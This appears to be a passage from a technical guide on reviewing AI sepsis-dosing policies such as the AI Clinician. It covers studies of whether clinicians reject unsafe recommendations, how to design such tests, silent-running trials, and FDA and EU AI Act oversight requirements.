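In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse, following a script, tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the dose. Two junior doctors who had stopped the dose then accepted it. They account for 5% of the 38 trials, but with so few trials the true rate could be from about 1% to 18%. In a real unit, an experienced nurse may well be the one to notice a dangerous dose, so a team should report separately how often nurses talk doctors into accepting bad advice and how often they talk them out of it.

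The unsafe doses were also easy to recognise. In a pilot, doctors agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. The 83% is therefore probably higher than the rate at which doctors would stop a moderate error, such as the 848 mL of fluid that the AI Clinician recommended for the patient recovering from bypass surgery. The final question, which asked doctors whether to stop the recommendation, may also have raised the figure, since nobody asks them this after each recommendation in ordinary use.

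### Whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice

The doctors in the simulation wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where these 19 looked. Because the 19 doctors were part of the same sample, the paper's results are not independent evidence about how often doctors stop unsafe advice.

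Each recommendation came with four explanations: the difference in estimated value between the recommended dose and the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important readings, and the three past cases that had most influenced the system. Doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. An explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant in such a small sample. Doctors also did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice. They may have recognised a bad dose from what they already knew about the patient.

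The experiment could not show whether a good explanation helps doctors catch unsafe advice, because the explanations for each patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The design does resemble one real risk, a system whose rationale sounds equally convincing for any dose. Testing whether such a rationale makes doctors more likely to accept a dangerous dose would also have required trials with no explanation.

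Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) made that comparison for antidepressants in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They gave 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, 17 short cases each. Five cases came without advice and twelve came with simulated recommendations, a third of which were wrong. Some recommendations had no explanation, some had a placebo explanation that said only that the advice came from the patient's diagnosis codes, and others listed features of the patient's history or gave prescribing rules. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1.

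| Advice | Clinicians' average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Wrong, with features of the patient's history | 0.262 |

Clinicians followed wrong advice often enough to lower their score significantly, while correct advice did not raise it significantly. None of the explanations prevented this harm. Scores were lowest when wrong advice came with the list of patient features, the only version of the wrong advice that was significantly worse than no advice when the researchers compared the explanations separately. Overall, clinicians scored 0.356 with advice, almost the same as without it. They would have scored 0.667 by following every recommendation, so they rejected much of the correct advice.

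Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media over two days, so the sample may not represent psychiatrists in general. Clinicians who said they knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% of the time for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. A team whose volunteers are mostly enthusiasts for the technology could badly misjudge how other staff will respond.

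A simpler design can separate the effect of showing clinicians a recommended dose from the effect of explaining it. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians worked with records from forty patients under three conditions: no advice, a recommended dose, and the dose with an explanation. Without the dose-only condition, the team could mistake the effect of the recommendation for the effect of the explanation. The study had only four junior and four senior clinicians, so one unusual person could change the result for a whole group.

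### Partial acceptance

These tests all measure whether clinicians accept or reject advice, but many clinicians do something in between. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* selected patients for whom the AI Clinician's advice differed from the most common treatment. Each of the 24 participants made three decisions with advice, and the researchers grouped the participants by what they said while deciding.

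Seven clinicians ignored the advice in every decision, although it sometimes made them doubt their own choice. Twelve negotiated, taking some parts of a recommendation and changing or postponing others. Three considered each recommendation and then either followed it completely or set it aside, mostly following it when they were unsure. Two trusted the system enough to accept at least part of its advice every time.

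In 14 of their 36 decisions, the negotiators agreed with the advice about one drug but not the other. Some accepted the treatment but changed the dose, or did the reverse. One doctor who had already decided to give fluid welcomed a specific volume because it meant one less decision to make. One participant would have delayed the recommended vasopressor, starting with fluids and adding it after a couple of hours if the patient did not respond.

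Simple concordance shows almost none of this. Participants chose the policy's combination of treatments in 42% of decisions with advice and 33% without it. This gap could easily be due to chance, as there were only 72 decisions with advice and 24 without. Agreement with the choice that most senior physicians had made without advice fell from 63% to 50% when participants received advice. Of the 36 decisions with advice that departed from this majority choice, only six fully matched the policy. In the other 30, participants chose a combination that neither the majority nor the policy had chosen.

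Partial acceptance matters because a policy's value estimate assumes that clinicians follow it in full. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 52, the doctor plans to give fluid, and the policy recommends a vasopressor with no fluid. If the doctor withholds fluid as advised but delays the vasopressor, the patient receives neither treatment and meets the hazard definition for untreated low blood pressure. Following either plan in full would have avoided this. One participant came close to this situation by postponing fluids after seeing a recommendation for a vasopressor. Reviewers who judged only the policy's recommendation would not see the treatment the patient ends up receiving.

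### Imperfect advice in complex cases

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* measured the quality of an AI system's advice and what physicians did with it. The system ranks treatments by outcomes in similar past patients and was not trained by reinforcement learning, so the results are evidence about how doctors respond to treatment advice, but not about how often a reinforcement learning policy gives bad advice.

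In the records of 6,928 patients that the developers held back from training, the advice had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' decisions. The researchers then compared complex cases with the rest, using four measures of complexity.

| Measure of complexity | Advantage over clinicians in complex cases | Change from other cases | Adjusted p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible treatments differ widely | −1.43 | −4.83 | 0.026 |
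| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | −2.98 | −6.00 | 0.026 |
| At least four plausible treatments | −1.70 | −4.78 | 0.09 |
| Severe organ failure | +2.37 | −0.14 | 0.94 |

The system's advantage fell significantly on the first two measures. The intervals around the negative values all include zero, so they do not show that the system was worse than clinicians in those cases. How ill the patients were made almost no difference on its own, so the researchers attribute the drop to complexity.

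The overall advantage of 2.97 is also somewhat suspect. The reward was mainly +15 for survival and −15 for death, so if the whole gain came from survival, and ignoring discounting, it would mean about ten fewer deaths per 100 patients. A gain that large is hard to believe when the system agreed with clinicians on 68% of fluid decisions and 91% of vasopressor decisions. The estimate came from weighted importance sampling and has the weaknesses described earlier.

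In the experiment, 228 American critical-care physicians each chose treatments for four to six complex patients from lists of 14 to 16 options. The researchers randomised them to see a single recommendation, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also made the decision for one randomly selected patient without advice. The outcome was whether the physician chose a treatment that the expert panel had given its highest rating for that patient.

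| Advice shown | Chose a best-rated treatment | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice | Odds ratio against no advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | | |
| Single recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63) |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22) |

No format differed significantly from unaided care. The confidence interval for the single recommendation excludes 1, but its p-value is 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons. Showing a single recommendation was significantly better than showing options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002), though partly because showing options to avoid did poorly. To detect a true rise from 47.1% to 56.3% with 80% power, the researchers would have needed about 460 decisions in each group, even if every decision were independent,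 but they had only 225 decisions made without advice.

The result also depends on the choice of analysis. The preregistered comparison, which used all seven levels of the panel's ratings, gave an odds ratio of only 1.22 for the single recommendation against no advice (interval 0.89 to 1.67). A supplementary model found a significant advantage (odds ratio 2.26, p = 0.008) after adjusting for the quality of the advice and counting treatments rated 6 or 7 as good enough. This was one of several alternative analyses, so it supports running a larger trial but does not justify setting aside the main result.

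### How physicians did better than the advice

Physicians with the single recommendation chose a best-rated treatment far more often than they would have by always following it. Unaided physicians chose the recommended treatment in 8.0% of decisions, compared with 26.8% for those who saw the recommendation. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations, which suggests some over-reliance.

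The more helpful change was towards neighbouring treatments, which matched the recommendation for one drug and differed by one level for the other. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring treatment in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice (p = 0.09). These choices were much more likely to be best-rated than choices further from the recommendation. For the woman with a blood sodium of 109, for example, the share of physicians who added a vasopressor and avoided fluids rose by 18 percentage points.

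The researchers call this advice adaptation and suggest that a surprising recommendation made physicians reassess the patient. Seven physicians, five of them in the single-recommendation group, wrote that the advice had made them think harder or reconsider the case. One felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision. The researchers planned the analysis of neighbouring treatments only after collecting the data, so it offers a possible explanation that another experiment should test.

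Moving part of the way towards a poor recommendation improves a physician's decision only if the best treatment lies in that direction, as it apparently often did in these six cases. In the Imperial simulation, the same behaviour moved vasopressor doses towards dangerous levels. With different patients, adapting poor advice could make decisions worse.

The other two formats, which listed options to consider or options to avoid, were meant to leave physicians more freedom, but they did not reduce over-reliance. Physicians who saw options to consider chose one of them in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% without advice. When the options to avoid included a good treatment, physicians chose the listed treatments in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without advice. A warning can therefore steer physicians away from a good treatment, and testing only for dangerous doses would not detect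 this harm.

### Designing a test for a particular policy

The bad recommendations in a test should come from the policy itself. The team can use recommendations that its expert panel rejected and violations found by the hazard counts, and include moderate errors as well as extreme ones. Reporting how often clinicians stop each kind of error shows where supervision is weakest. If clinicians rarely notice a fault, or the chart lacks the information that would expose it, the developers have to remove the fault or block the recommendation, because supervision will not protect patients from it.

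The test should show doctors the recommendation at the same point they will see it in practice, such as when they open the chart. In the Imperial simulation, doctors committed to a dose before seeing the advice. This lets the researchers measure how much each prescription changed, but committing first may make doctors harder to influence. In the experiment with complex cases, physicians saw the advice while deciding.

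Clinicians should make some decisions without advice, so the team can see how they perform alone on the same cases. For other decisions, they should receive control advice, such as the most common treatment for similar patients or a plausible dose picked at random. If clinicians improve as much with the random dose as with the policy's, the improvement came from being prompted to think again, and a simple reminder might work as well.

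Bad advice should also be infrequent. When a third of the recommendations are wrong, doctors soon learn to be suspicious. Making bad advice rare increases the number of decisions needed, and several decisions from one doctor carry less information than the same number from different doctors. If *m* is the number of decisions per doctor and ρ the correlation between them, the number of decisions has to be divided by

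$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If responses from the same doctor have a correlation of 0.2, showing ten unsafe recommendations to each of 38 doctors gives 380 responses, which carry as much information as 136 independent ones. Showing two to each of 190 doctors also gives 380 responses, but these carry as much information as 317 independent ones. Recruiting more doctors therefore adds more information than giving each doctor more cases.

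The main result should be the quality of the treatment the clinician finally orders. The expert panel should rate any ordered combination that neither the policy nor the clinician first proposed. The team should also report how often clinicians accepted bad advice, rejected good advice, or moved their dose towards advice they had rejected. An average over all decisions could hide a few dangerous orders among many small improvements.

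### Fatigue, workload and repeated use

Even well-designed tests of this kind have favourable conditions. The simulation allowed doctors about seven minutes per patient, without time pressure. Participants in the computer-based studies spent one to two minutes on each written case, without interruption. A doctor responsible for many patients at night has less time to look for the reason behind an odd dose, and may more readily accept one that looks roughly right. None of these experiments measured how much less often doctors catch bad recommendations under such conditions.

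The experiments also do not show what happens with long use. No doctor in the sepsis experiments made more than 16 decisions. A unit with ten sepsis patients and a policy that advises every four hours would receive 60 recommendations a day. Staff may check the advice less carefully after several weeks of sensible recommendations, or stop reading it after several weeks of odd ones. Doctors who rely on the system for months might also become less practised at choosing doses themselves, which would make its errors harder for them to recognise.

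An experiment with one decision per patient also leaves out the patient's response. On a ward, a doctor who accepts a recommendation for too much vasopressor may see the blood pressure climb and reduce the dose within minutes, so the experiment can exaggerate the harm. It can also miss the harm from repeated doses of fluid that each look acceptable. Intensive-care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure and leave the nurse to adjust the infusion, so the nurse could correct a bad recommendation, or carry it out while the doctor is elsewhere. A mannequin also lacks many of the bedside signs that clinicians trust more than the recorded data.

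Participants also knew that researchers were observing them, and most of those in the experiment with complex cases worked at academic hospitals and rated themselves as experts in sepsis. A team can better approximate ordinary conditions by running simulations that last a whole shift, with several patients, interruptions, and only one or two unsafe recommendations, sometimes near the end. Participants should include the junior doctors and nurses who work at night. Repeating the exercise after participants have used the system on simulated patients for several weeks would show whether they still catch the errors they caught at first.

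## What a review must establish before the policy is used on patients

Once a team has settled the panel's objections and tested how clinicians handle the advice, it has to close the review by stating which version of the policy may go forward, for which patients and users, and what would stop it. The next step is silent running, in which the policy processes live patient data but the treating staff don't see its output, so the policy doesn't affect treatment.

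### The review record

The team should write down its decision in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Policy version | The exact program, including its data extraction, random seed and blocked doses |
| Cases | Number, hospitals and years, and which cases were random and which were targeted |
| Raters | Profession, experience, employer, and any part in building the policy |
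| Objections | Grounds, check against the chart, count over the dataset and resolution, including objections that raters withdrew |
| Exclusions | Patients the policy must not advise on, doses it must not recommend, and how the software enforces both |
| Stopping rules | Results that would end the review or the silent running, fixed before anyone sees the counts |

The version entry should identify the program rather than the paper describing it. The AI Clinician's public code differed slightly from the published description, so a team that relied on the paper would have reviewed a different policy from the one in the code.

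Exclusions protect patients only if the software can apply them at the bedside. A team may leave dying patients out of its cases because their doctors have limited treatment. If the hospital records those limits only in free-text notes, the live policy may still recommend treatment for such patients.

Stopping rules matter because a team that keeps looking will eventually get a good result by chance. Suppose 5% of recommendations are faulty and the panel reviews them in batches of 20. A batch has no faults 36% of the time. If the team closes the review at the first clean batch, the chance that it finishes within five batches is

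$$1-\left(1-0.95^{20}\right)^5\approx 0.89$$

although nobody has improved the policy. The team should fix the number of cases in advance and report every batch.

### One objection from first flag to repeat test

The example starts with a real objection to the AI Clinician. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, showed doctors and nurses the case of a 45-year-old woman with sepsis who had needed a ventilator and dialysis. Seven hours into treatment, her mean blood pressure was 99 and she was passing very little urine. Her clinicians were giving fluid at 136 and the AI Clinician recommended 252. (The paper gives no units, but the system's registered trial uses mL per hour.)

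Two nurses objected to the fluid. One was worried about fluid overload and wanted other measures, such as diuretics, alongside any fluid. The other would have reduced the fluid because the blood pressure had already reached its target. A third nurse accepted the reason for giving fluid but wanted staff to keep monitoring urine output. The hazard scenario for fluid overload would not have flagged this recommendation, because it requires a gain of more than 10 litres and the woman's recorded balance was 6 (presumably litres).

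Micocci and colleagues did not follow up on the objection, so the rest of this example is invented. The review team checks the chart and finds that the woman's lactate was 10, far above normal, which may mean that her tissues still needed more blood flow. Dialysis could also remove excess fluid. The team withdraws the objection for her but keeps it for patients with normal lactate and adequate blood pressure who pass little urine and have already gained more than 5 litres of fluid.

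The dataset contains 2,400 decisions about such patients. The policy recommends more than 200 mL per hour in 312 of them (13%), while clinicians gave that much in 96 (4%). The policy fails because 13% exceeds the 5% limit the team had set in advance. The developers trace most of the 312 recommendations to nine states that combine patients who pass urine with patients who don't. They split these states by urine output and retrain the policy.

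By the same definition, the new policy makes 72 such recommendations (3%). Because the developers used these patients for the repair, the team also counts such recommendations in records it had held back, and finds 21 in 600 decisions (3.5%). The policy only just passes, because the 95% confidence interval reaches almost 5% even before allowing for several decisions coming from one patient. The team then checks whether the repair caused the opposite fault, too little fluid for patients in shock who pass no urine, and shows raters a sample of the changed doses without saying which version produced them. If these checks find no problems, the team closes the objection but continues to count such recommendations during silent running.

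### Silent running and the AI Clinician protocol

Most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, according to *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review of precision medicine in critical care. The AI Clinician's developers registered two prospective studies at London hospitals. The protocol for the first, registered as NCT05287477, is Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (March 2022). The Health Research Authority's ethics summary, also titled *AI Clinician XP1*, describes a "shadow mode" in which duty clinicians do not receive the results, then a second stage that shows clinicians the recommendations.

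MedPath's registry entry, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, lists senior registrars, intensive-care fellows and consultants as the evaluators who see the advice. Each evaluator enters the rates of fluid and vasopressor they would give, sees the AI Clinician's suggested dose, and then enters their rates again. They also score the suggested dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high".

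The entry lists five primary endpoints and no secondary ones:

- the share of essential and optional data fields that are available around the clock;
- the patients' characteristics, hourly organ failure scores and deaths;
- the doses that patients actually received;
- the evaluators' seniority, doses and ratings;
- delays, drop-outs and other technical problems.

The researchers planned to report the median difference between the AI Clinician's doses and the evaluators', with the interquartile range. Both figures could be small even if some of the advice were dangerous. If 80% of the doses were sensible, 10% far too high and 10% far too low, the median difference would be close to zero and the interquartile range narrow. The planned percentages for each rating would be more useful, particularly if the researchers also described every dose rated "certainly" too high or too low. The entry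 gives no threshold at which the system would fail.

Other parts of the design limit what the study could show. The study includes only patients who stay in intensive care for more than 24 hours, but nobody knows who will stay that long when treatment starts. The target of 15 participants is small, and the entry doesn't specify whether it means patients, doctors or both. If it means 15 patients with one recommendation each, and no recommendation is faulty, the true fault rate could still be as high as 18%. The entry also justifies the study by claiming that mortality was lowest when doses matched the policy's, although Gottesman and colleagues had obtained the same pattern with random doses.

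XP1 began in March 2022 and was due to finish in August 2024, according to Syfrah (2022), a website that tracks registered trials. When the researchers last updated the entry, in October 2023, Imperial's hospitals were recruiting but University College London's were not. The study's status is now "unknown", and its results do not appear to have been published.

MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, the registration for the follow-on study, gives a slightly different account of XP1. It says, in the past tense, that off-duty doctors reviewed pseudonymised batches of patient data. Reviewing batches can test the advice on British patients, but it is a weaker test of whether the system can produce a dose in time for a live decision. XP2 was to run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units, with a target of 64 participants. Doctors would say whether the dose seemed appropriate, whether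 they would change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if the system were about to give the dose automatically. *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), another copy of the registration, lists planned dates of February to June 2023 and an unknown status. No results from this study seem to be available either.

### What live data can and cannot show

Silent running is good at exposing faults in the data supply. Researchers usually train policies on complete records, but a live system has only the data that have arrived so far. A blood sample taken at 8:00 may have no result until 9:00, although the finished record shows the value at 8:00. Units can also differ. The creatinine of 194 in Micocci and colleagues' case is plausible in micromoles per litre, the usual British unit, and equals about 2.2 milligrams per decilitre, the unit American hospitals use. If developers forgot to convert it,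 a policy trained on American records would assign the patient to the wrong state.

The policy's live advice can also be implausible in ways that past records did not reveal, perhaps because a new monitor produces more false readings. Reviewers can check the patient soon afterwards and ask the treating doctor about findings that never reached the chart. They should do this only after the doctor has made the decision, because otherwise the run is no longer silent.

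Drift is a gradual change in the patients, the data or the way clinicians treat. Suppose the policy recommended a vasopressor in 30% of decisions during the review, and now makes 200 recommendations a week. If the decisions were independent, chance alone would keep the weekly figure between about 24% and 36% in 95% of weeks. An alarm set at these limits would still go off falsely two or three times a year. Several decisions from the same patient make the figure vary more, so the team should set the limits from several weeks of real data. It should also track groups separately, because a rise in one can cancel out a fall in another.

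Silent running cannot show what would happen if clinicians acted on the policy's advice. Suppose the policy recommends 800 mL of fluid at 8:00, nobody gives it, and the patient's blood pressure stays low. The policy may recommend 800 mL again at 12:00 and at 16:00. The team can't tell whether, if the patient had received the first dose, the policy would have stopped there or gone on to recommend all 2.4 litres. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* makes the general point that a policy must work for the conditions patients reach after it has changed their treatment. No patient reaches those conditions during silent running. Comparing patients whose treatment matched the advice with those whose treatment didn't doesn't help, because live data are confounded for the same reasons as old records.

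To measure the effect of the advice, researchers have to show it in some places and hide it in others. Critical Care Reviews describes a sepsis trial in which electronic alerts appeared to nurses and doctors on the intervention wards, while the same program ran unseen for the comparison group. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation* describes a current intensive care trial that compares visible and hidden alerts about unusual treatment decisions. Running the program in both groups lets researchers compare patients for whom it gave similar advice. For a dosing policy, randomising whole units would be safer than randomising individual patients, since a doctor who has seen the advice for one patient may apply it to the next.

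### Who would act on the advice

The team must decide who may act on the advice before it appears on a ward. Both registered studies of the AI Clinician recruited only senior doctors as users, but nurses and junior doctors do much of the dose adjustment. Micocci and colleagues interviewed five clinicians and three nurses from three hospitals in one London trust, according to their methods section (the abstract gives nine participants). In these hospitals, experienced nurses adjust vasopressors within a prescribed range.

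A policy that recommends a single dose fits badly into this arrangement. At seven hours, the woman's clinicians were giving a vasopressor dose of 0.20 and the AI Clinician recommended 0.07. A senior nurse could not see why it recommended any vasopressor once her blood pressure had reached its target. If the recommended dose is outside the prescribed range, a nurse needs to know whether to ignore it or call a doctor. The policy could avoid some of these conflicts by taking the prescribed range and target into account.

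One newly qualified doctor would follow the system at night only if its advice seemed sensible and agreed with the doctor's own view, and would still prefer a colleague's opinion. If every doctor did this, the system would rarely change treatment. Other participants thought it would be more useful for starting treatment or deciding when to reduce treatment.

These interviews can uncover such problems but can't show how common they are. They took place by video call and covered one patient, without the pressure of a real shift. The paper also states that the system's small changes in fluid volume had no effect on patient outcomes, which interviews about a past case cannot establish.

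### What reporting standards and regulators ask for

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support, so it would apply to a study such as XP2. Experts agreed on it through repeated rounds of voting. Researchers who follow it should describe the clinicians who used the system as well as the patients, and report how often users departed from the advice and why, any errors that occurred, and any changes to the system during the study. It sets no minimum number of experts and no acceptable fault rate.

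In the United States, much depends on whether the software is legally a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from that definition. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. The fourth, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and revised its interpretation of the criteria, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

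A panel's approval would not satisfy the fourth criterion, because that criterion concerns the clinician using the software. The AI Clinician's charts would probably not satisfy it either, because they do not explain the dose. A table showing the number of patients and the estimated value for each dose would come closer. But a doctor treating shock may have only minutes to read it, and JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* (2026) warns that time-critical use can bring software under FDA oversight. Software that fails a criterion loses its exemption from device regulation, but it isn't banned. Developers also have less FDA guidance on what evidence to collect, because the agency withdrew its 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of such software on 7 January, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports.

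Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand the system's limits, watch for over-reliance, override its output and stop it. A hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Testing whether clinicians catch bad recommendations would provide good evidence of whether this oversight works, although the Act does not prescribe such a test.

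These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postpones most high-risk obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The second group includes medical devices (National Law Review, 2026) and would probably include a dosing policy.

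### Changes that call for a new review

A review applies to one policy in one setting. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* compares monitoring imaging software after approval to a car's regular roadworthiness test, and calls for clinical teams to take part. Some changes should also trigger a new review, even if monitoring has not found a problem.

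| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The recommended doses | Value estimate and hazard counts in full, panel review of changed doses, silent running |
| New hospital | The meaning of the data, the mix of patients, usual treatment | Data checks, local hazard counts, a new random sample with local raters, silent running |
| New guideline or trial result | Hazard definitions, panel ratings, usual treatment | Ratings and hazard counts for the treatments concerned, and any objection that was waiting for the evidence |
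| New dose range | The available treatments and the number of patients behind each | Set-up questions, retraining and all the checks that follow it |
| New users or display | How often people catch bad advice | Tests with those users, but no new panel if the doses are the same |

After retraining, the team can save work by running the old and new versions on the same recorded decisions. If *d* is the share of decisions for which the dose changed, *q* the fault rate among the changed doses and $p_{\text{old}}$ the old version's fault rate, then

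$$p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{old}}+d\,q$$

because any fault among the unchanged doses was already a fault in the old version. Suppose the first review put the old fault rate below 5%, 8% of doses have changed, and a sample of 60 changed doses contains no faults. The fault rate among the changed doses is then probably below 5% too, so the new version's overall rate is at most about 5.4%. The team should also inspect the changed doses that look most dangerous.

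This shortcut fails if retraining changes most of the policy, as happened when Gottesman and colleagues changed only the random starting point of the clustering. A review of the earlier policy would then be of little use for the new one. The formula also doesn't apply to a new hospital, where a dose that was right for the original patients may be wrong.

Retraining on data collected after the launch is also difficult because the policy's own advice has influenced the treatments in those records. If doctors followed the advice for most patients but overrode it for those who looked especially ill, the recommended dose will seem safer than it is. The hospital should therefore store the advice that staff saw, the dose they gave and their reason for any override. It should also keep the last approved version of the policy ready to run in case the new one fails.
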